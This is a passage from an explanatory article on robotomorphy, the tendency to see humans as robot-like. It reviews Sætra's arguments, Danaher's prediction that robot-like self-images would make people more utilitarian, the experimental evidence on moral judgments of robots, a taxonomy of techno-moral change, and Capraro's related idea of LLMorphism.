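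The book is a weaker example than it seems. One of its best-known pieces of advice is that someone looking for a flat in a market where good ones go at once should view the first 37% of the flats they have time for without taking any, then take the next one that is better than all of those. Even someone who follows this rule perfectly will get the best flat only about 37% of the time. Christian and Griffiths find results like this consoling, because a person who used a good method shouldn't blame themselves for a bad outcome. Someone can also follow the rule without wanting to be more like a computer.

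Sætra's next example is nudging, which the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made popular. A nudge changes how people encounter a choice while leaving every option open. For example, an employer can enrol new staff in a pension scheme automatically and let them opt out. Sætra thinks nudging treats people "like wayward and primitive robots" whom someone more rational must steer onto better paths.

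Nudging does rely on a standard of rationality that people often fail to meet, but that standard didn't come from robots. Thaler and Sunstein contrast real people with "Econs", the perfectly rational agents of economic theory, which economists were using before computers existed. Nudging also requires less of people than Sætra's argument suggests. The employer who makes the pension automatic is adapting the paperwork to people who put things off, rather than trying to turn them into Econs. There are good objections to nudging, such as that it lets officials steer citizens who don't notice it, but they apply whether or not the officials think of citizens as machines.

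In his conclusion Sætra makes the more modest claim that nudging and scientific management "might easily gain ground with robotomorphy". That could be true even if neither depends on it. Managers already wanted workers who performed like machines when Frederick Taylor published *The Principles of Scientific Management* in 1911, before anyone had used the word "robot". *Social Robots and Society* traces the word to *R.U.R.*, a play Karel Čapek wrote in 1920 about artificial workers in a factory.

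Chess is Sætra's best example, because machines have become the standard by which people judge human players. He writes that the strongest human players now compete only to be the best human, and that while they play, the audience mostly wants to know how programs such as Stockfish and AlphaZero evaluate their moves. Broadcasts often show the evaluation beside the board, so even a beginner can see at once that a grandmaster has blundered.

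But chess players agree on what they are trying to do, and the programs are better at it, so it makes sense to defer to them about which move is strongest. Their evaluations assume near-perfect replies, though, so they can mislead in games between people. Mikhail Tal, world champion in the early 1960s, was famous for sacrifices that later analysis often showed to be unsound, and he won with them because his opponents couldn't find the refutation during the game. A standard of perfect play is a much worse guide to choosing a career or bringing up a child, where people don't agree on what counts as winning.

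Sætra also worries about the loss of eccentricity. Apple's 1997 "Think different" advertisement celebrated people like Einstein and Picasso, whose peculiarities seemed to be part of what made them special, whereas engineers would treat a quirk in a computer as an error. He was writing in 2021, when game-playing programs were the obvious examples of machine intelligence. Chatbots have since made machines a less convincing symbol of pure reason, because they can invent a court case and cite it confidently. People who model themselves on today's machines might pick up different faults from the ones Sætra had in mind.

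### Who counts as normal

Robots can also teach people what is normal. Sætra points to therapists who use robots to show autistic children how to behave, although robots can imitate only a small part of human social behaviour. Robots are also fairly uniform. They rarely represent people with syndromes or disorders, and Sætra adds that they fail to reflect human diversity in colour and gender. Following the feminist scholar Donna Haraway, he suggests that robots may embody a masculine ideal of rationality, disinterestedness and strength.

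This worry applies even if nobody believes that people are robots. A child who sees only white, able-bodied dolls may learn the same lesson about who is normal. In therapy, adults choose which behaviour the robot demonstrates, and an autistic child's parents might reasonably ask why it should be eye contact. Designers could partly address this worry by making robots more varied, even if people still believed that humans are machines.

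Sætra argues that if people accept only what scientists can prove or engineers can build into a robot, they will have no room for the soul, God or Mother Earth. Religious and indigenous ways of understanding the world would then become what Hobbes called superstition. Hobbes's definition, though, depends on public permission rather than scientific proof. In the passage Sætra quotes, fear of invisible powers is religion when it rests on tales "publicly allowed" and superstition when it doesn't. This suits Sætra's theme of power because it raises the question of who decides which beliefs are respectable.

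Seeing humans as machines doesn't by itself rule out religion. When Hobbes compared the heart to a spring, he referred to an "Artificer" who designed the body, and a believer can think of people as machines that God made. Danaher observes that theists who hold that God designed humans for a purpose don't conclude that humans matter less. The threat to religion comes from the further belief that only what science can establish is real, which many people held before there were robots. Other traditions can also contribute to the debate about robots. *Social Robots and Society* calls for more intercultural work and highlights research that draws on Ubuntu, an African tradition in which people become persons through their relationships with others.

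### What Sætra concedes

Sætra thinks the synthetic method produces real knowledge and could benefit people's health and the economy. He also thinks robotomorphy does less harm when researchers try to include emotion, the body and conscious experience in their models than when they leave out whatever their technology can't handle. He doesn't reject the study of behaviour, but he thinks it gives an incomplete picture of human life unless researchers also study experience.

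Sætra's most important concession is that earlier ideas of humanity may have been just as arbitrary and oppressive as the robotic one. A Victorian doctor, for example, might have thought women too emotional for university. This concession makes it harder for Sætra to object to robotomorphy simply because it changes how people see themselves. He has to show that the new idea is worse than the old one in some particular way, as he tries to do for love with Maslow's distinction. He doesn't make a comparable case for rationality, where the older ideal was already narrow and often excluded women.

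Sætra also considers robotomorphy inevitable, but thinks awareness of how it works could reduce some of its effects. He gives no evidence for either claim. Awareness might do little to stop people from picking up machine metaphors, which they use without thinking. It is more likely to stop them from treating robots as ideals, because a person who feels inadequate beside a machine can ask why they should want to be like it.

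## How other scholars have used and extended the idea

In April 2021 John Danaher, whose ethical behaviourism Sætra had criticised, discussed robotomorphy in an essay on his blog. He credited Sætra with the idea and extended it by suggesting that the more people see themselves as robot-like, the more likely they are to reason like utilitarians, who hold that the right act is the one with the best overall results.

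### Would robot-like people become utilitarians?

Most people don't reason that way now. The psychologist Joshua Greene studied dilemmas in which someone can sacrifice one person to save several. His participants also cared about things that didn't change the number of deaths, such as whether the agent intended the harm and how close he was to the victim.

Danaher's first premise is that people expect robots, more than humans, to judge by outcomes. He relies mainly on experiments by Bertram Malle and colleagues, which *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (2023) summarises. Participants found it more permissible for a robot than for a human to sacrifice one person to save four. They blamed humans considerably more for acting than for holding back, but blamed robots almost as much for holding back as for acting. Danaher also cites *How Humans Judge Machines*, in which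 César Hidalgo and colleagues report experiments on over 6,000 people in the United States.

His second premise is that people may come to interpret their own behaviour as robot-like. If they do, he argues, they may hold themselves to the standard they already apply to robots, and care less about intentions and about duties such as loyalty. He calls the argument highly speculative. He predicts what ordinary people will believe, but doesn't say the change would be good.

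The weak point is the step from seeing oneself as a robot to accepting the standard of impartiality that people apply to robots. Whether that step follows depends on why people apply the standard. Perhaps they expect robots to be impartial because robots have no family to be loyal to. If so, a woman who decides that her brain is a kind of computer has as much reason as before to save her sister first. Or perhaps they expect it because robots are tools for doing a job. In that case the standard comes with the job, and we already apply it to some humans, such as ambulance dispatchers, who are not supposed to favour their own streets.

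Danaher's caveats make the difficulty worse. He mentions tentative findings that people judge a robot more as they would judge a human when it acts more like one, and he concedes that the two standards may differ partly because people dissociate themselves from robots. Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), found the difference in standards when participants saw a mechanical-looking robot, but not a humanoid one. So if people stopped seeing themselves as very different from robots, they might start judging robots by the human standard instead of judging themselves by the robotic one. Danaher's argument does not establish which would happen.

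He gives three reasons for finding his prediction plausible. First, utilitarians would welcome the shift, and so might effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do the most good. Second, Ryan Jackson and colleagues found that when a machine asks a question implying that it is willing to break a moral norm, people become more willing to break the norm themselves. Third, Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argue that if automated cars prove safer than human drivers, people who still drive themselves should take extra precautions. These are reasons to expect machines to influence morality, but none requires people to see themselves as robots, since a driver can fit a speed limiter simply because it prevents crashes.

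Later experiments also cast doubt on the first premise. Malle's participants compared saving more people with doing nothing, an option that Sundvall and colleagues removed in *Innocence over utilitarianism*. In their eight experiments, with 3,752 participants in total, a rescuer had to save either one innocent victim of an accident or the two people who had caused it. Participants thought better of a robot that saved the innocent person, and a web survey of about 19,000 people showed the same pattern. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (2023) describes a version at sea, in which two drunk people had caused the emergency. Participants accepted either choice from a human lifeguard but condemned a robot for making the utilitarian choice to save the two drunks, which is the reverse of what Danaher's premise would suggest.

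Other results are just as mixed. Komatsu and colleagues found that people applied the same norms to humans and robots. In *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (2025), participants found an AI's choices less permissible overall, and in one experiment they preferred the utilitarian choice only when a human was driving. Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, also found differences when lives were not at stake, using games in which one player proposes how to split a resource. When the other player could not refuse, people judged offers from a language model less appropriate than offers from a person. When the other player could refuse, they thought it more appropriate to reject a model's offer than a person's.

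On this evidence, people often judge machines differently, and sometimes more strictly, but they don't consistently expect them to be utilitarians. If people held themselves to the same standard as robots, they might just become less forgiving. They would then blame the lifeguard who saved the two drunks, which they don't do now.

Machines might still weaken loyalty more directly. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) reports that language models consistently endorse fairness when asked what is right and follow it in their own decisions, but predict that humans will act from loyalty. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to report a friend for cheating may therefore get sterner advice than another friend would give. If many people followed such advice, loyalty might count for less, as Danaher predicts, but they would be doing what a machine recommended rather than thinking of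 themselves as machines. A commitment to fairness can also forbid sacrificing one person for the benefit of others.

### Six ways technology changes morality

In 2023 Danaher and Sætra published a taxonomy of techno-moral change, meaning change in moral beliefs and practices caused by technology. They describe six mechanisms in three domains.

| Domain | What technology changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
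| Decisions | The options people have | Ventilators can keep a body alive after the brain has died, which preserves organs for donation |
| Decisions | The costs of a choice | Contraception cut the yearly risk of pregnancy from over 85% to under 5%, and sex outside marriage lost much of its stigma |
| Relationships | Who people can relate to | People befriend distant strangers online, and perhaps robots |
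| Relationships | Burdens and expectations | Smartphones lead colleagues to expect prompt replies |
| Relationships | The balance of power | Buyers compare car prices online, and salespeople bargain more honestly |
| Perception | Information, mental models and metaphors | Ultrasound presents the foetus as a separate being, and robots encourage people to see humans as robot-like |

Danaher and Sætra use robotomorphy as one example of the sixth mechanism. They compare it with the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek's account of ultrasound, in which the scan leads expectant parents to see the foetus as a possible patient. The parents' earlier beliefs partly determine what they then think they should do. Someone who already regards the foetus as a child may feel more strongly that it deserves protection, while someone else may see a patient in whose life doctors can intervene. Danaher and Sætra think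 the moral effects of new mental models are similarly hard to predict. The comparison is limited because a scan gives parents new information about a particular foetus, whereas people learn nothing new about themselves by looking at a robot.

The taxonomy helps separate robotomorphy from other effects of the same machines. For instance, the drift towards one-sided love that Sætra predicts belongs under the fourth mechanism, changed expectations within relationships. Danaher and Sætra stress that one technology can work through several mechanisms at once.

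Including robotomorphy in the taxonomy doesn't show that it happens, however, and Danaher and Sætra don't claim that any mechanism matters more than the others. They also acknowledge that the worry is older than modern robots. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication, anticipated much of it in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950).

Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink reply in *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025) that the taxonomy leaves out moral concepts. Ventilators created a new physical state, but doctors also needed the concept of brain death to justify disconnecting patients and removing their organs. That concept gained ground after a Harvard committee's report in 1968. They call concepts "second-order mediators" because technology first changes people's options, relationships or perceptions, and concepts then turn those changes into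 rights and duties. They think it plausible that all moral change works this way, but their criticism requires only that it often does.

Hopster and colleagues don't mention robotomorphy, but their argument helps explain why seeing people as machines doesn't lead to one fixed moral judgment. A teacher who sees an idle pupil as a malfunctioning machine might stop blaming him and look for the fault, or she might write him off as defective, depending on how she applies concepts such as blame and responsibility. They add that familiar concepts can also hold back moral change. A surgeon may think of the body as a machine and still believe that she needs the patient's consent to operate.

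Sætra's argument about love fits their account well, since he worries that people will change the concept of love until robots qualify. Robotomorphy as a whole fits less well, because someone who comes to see humans as robots has already changed her concept of a human being, and it is hard to separate the change in perception from the change in concepts.

Sætra had presented recursion, in which altered self-images shape the next robots, as the most distinctive feature of robotomorphy, but his taxonomy with Danaher covers only the influence of technology on morality. In their reply, Hopster and colleagues sketch an expanded version in which changes in morality affect how people design and use technology in turn. Sætra's loop would fit into that version.

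### From humanoid bodies to fluent text

The philosopher Cindy Friedman discusses robotomorphy in *Artefacts of Change*, which cites Sætra's 2019 article and his 2021 paper. She asks how humanoid robots might change people's relations with technology, with each other and with themselves, and she places robotomorphy under people's relations with themselves. She pairs it with "reverse anthropomorphisation", a term she takes from R. A. Jones.

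Friedman argues that because a humanoid robot looks and behaves like us while we remain acutely aware that it is mechanical, we may come to think of ourselves as mechanical too. She notes that some roboticists invite the comparison. Hiroshi Ishiguro, who built a robotic replica of himself, says his work stems from an interest in what makes us human. Sætra emphasised the comfort of comparing ourselves with something we understand. Friedman relies instead on resemblance, so the robot's body matters to her explanation in a way it did not in Sætra's example of computer memory.

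But knowing that a robot is mechanical could just as easily remind people that they are different from it, a possibility Friedman also describes. Saudi Arabia gave honorary citizenship to a humanoid robot called Sophia, which has also appeared at a United Nations meeting. People who agreed with Aristotle that taking part in politics is distinctively human may now look for some other quality that Sophia lacks. Friedman doesn't explain what would lead people to one response rather than the other. She presents both as possibilities to consider before humanoid robots, which she describes as still fairly rudimentary, become common.

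In May 2026, Valerio Capraro introduced the term LLMorphism for the belief that humans think like language models. People can form this belief even when the machine has no humanoid body. For most of history only humans produced open-ended, meaningful language, so people had good reason to treat fluent speech as a sign of a mind. This leads them to anthropomorphise chatbots, and Capraro thinks it also tempts them to infer the reverse, that their own minds work like the models. He rejects that inference partly because human speakers, unlike the models, have bodies, needs, memories and obligations, and have to answer for what they say.

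He describes two routes by which the belief could spread. In analogical transfer, people notice that two systems are alike in one respect and infer that they are alike in others. A student who sees that both she and a chatbot finish familiar phrases might conclude that all her thinking is pattern completion. In metaphorical availability, terms such as "training data", "prompting" and "hallucination" enter everyday speech, and people use them to describe their own minds because the words are readily available, even if they never make such a comparison.

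Capraro accepts some comparisons, because humans also predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned. The bias begins when people treat these partial similarities as a general account of human thought.

He predicts five kinds of harm:

- Employers who see staff as generators of output may think that replacing them is justified in principle as well as cheaper.
- Institutions may mistake fluent writing for expertise, and schools may mistake it for understanding.
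- People may describe an action as output from earlier inputs, and stop asking about the person's reasons, intentions or negligence.
- Doctors may attend to what patients say and overlook how they look, and so underestimate the illness of someone who describes it calmly and well.
- People may judge claims by whether they sound plausible instead of whether there is evidence for them.

Some of these harms have other obvious causes. Employers want to cut costs whatever they believe about the mind, and teachers gave good marks to fluent but empty essays long before chatbots existed. The third harm resembles Danaher's prediction, since both expect intentions to matter less. But Danaher imagines people still holding one another to a standard based on results, while Capraro fears they will hold one another less accountable. Capraro grants that people can be responsible for behaviour that has a mechanistic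 explanation. The harm would come if they accepted the explanation instead of asking whether someone is to blame.

He also expects some people to resist the comparison. Those who believe in a soul will probably reject it outright. Nurses, therapists and teachers of small children have reason to resist it because they deal every day with parts of life that text doesn't capture, and people trained in the humanities may resist it too. He is unsure about heavy users of language models. They might absorb the comparison, as the history of scientists turning tools into theories suggests, or they might learn enough about the technology to see how it differs from them.

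Capraro says there is no direct evidence yet of how common LLMorphism is or what effects it has. He proposes a questionnaire, which might ask whether respondents believe that people speak by predicting the next word, learn and create by recombining patterns, invent explanations of their behaviour afterwards, and reason to sound plausible more than to find the truth. But each of these beliefs exaggerates a real finding. Next-word prediction, for example, can partly model the brain's responses to language. Capraro defines LLMorphism as a bias, so a high score wouldn't be enough to show that someone has it, because she might have read the research and drawn a cautious conclusion. Sætra's 2021 definition avoids this problem because it is neutral.

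Sætra and Capraro also have different machines in mind. Sætra's is a flawless calculator, and people who compare themselves with it feel slow and irrational and try to become more exact. Capraro's generates fluent text that may or may not be true. People who see themselves as that kind of machine are more likely to lower their standards, because if everyone merely produces plausible sentences, it seems normal for a colleague not to check his facts.

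Each picture partly reflects when it was written. In 2021 Sætra repeated the warning that computers lack common sense and general intelligence, and wrote that robots were still free of human emotions. In May 2026 Capraro, citing a 2024 article by Mahowald and colleagues, described language models as strong at producing coherent text but more limited in reasoning, knowledge of the world and social understanding. His remark about reasoning already looks dated, because by late 2026 language models had solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. They still often guessed, though, when they didn't know a fact. Someone who looks to current AI for a picture of herself can find both the calculator Sætra described and the fluent talker Capraro described.

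Capraro's logical point still holds after these advances, because a machine can prove theorems without thinking as mathematicians do. But his suggested remedy, drawing people's attention to the differences between themselves and language models, is a little harder to apply because reasoning is no longer a convincing example of such a difference. Having a body and being answerable to other people are still convincing examples.

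### Who uses the word

Capraro traces LLMorphism to the older literature on mechanomorphism and doesn't cite Sætra, so the idea is a parallel development rather than an extension of robotomorphy.

Uses of the term "robotomorphy" are hard to find. Sætra used it in his own papers and in a 2021 talk at Østfold University College. The clearest cases of other scholars taking it up are Danaher's essay and Friedman's article. The 2023 taxonomy is not independent of Sætra, because he co-wrote it. Friedman gives the concept only part of a short subsection, and Danaher uses it mainly as a starting point for his own prediction. Neither tests it or criticises it at length.

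Scholars also use other words for the same idea. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) lists "mechanomorphism", "technomorphism" and "computationalism" as names for attributing machine characteristics to humans, but not "robotomorphy". Hoorn and Tuinhof coined the near-identical "robotomorphism" for a different phenomenon in the same year as Sætra's first article. Anyone who searches only for "robotomorphy" will miss most of the relevant research, including Kim and McGill's experiments.
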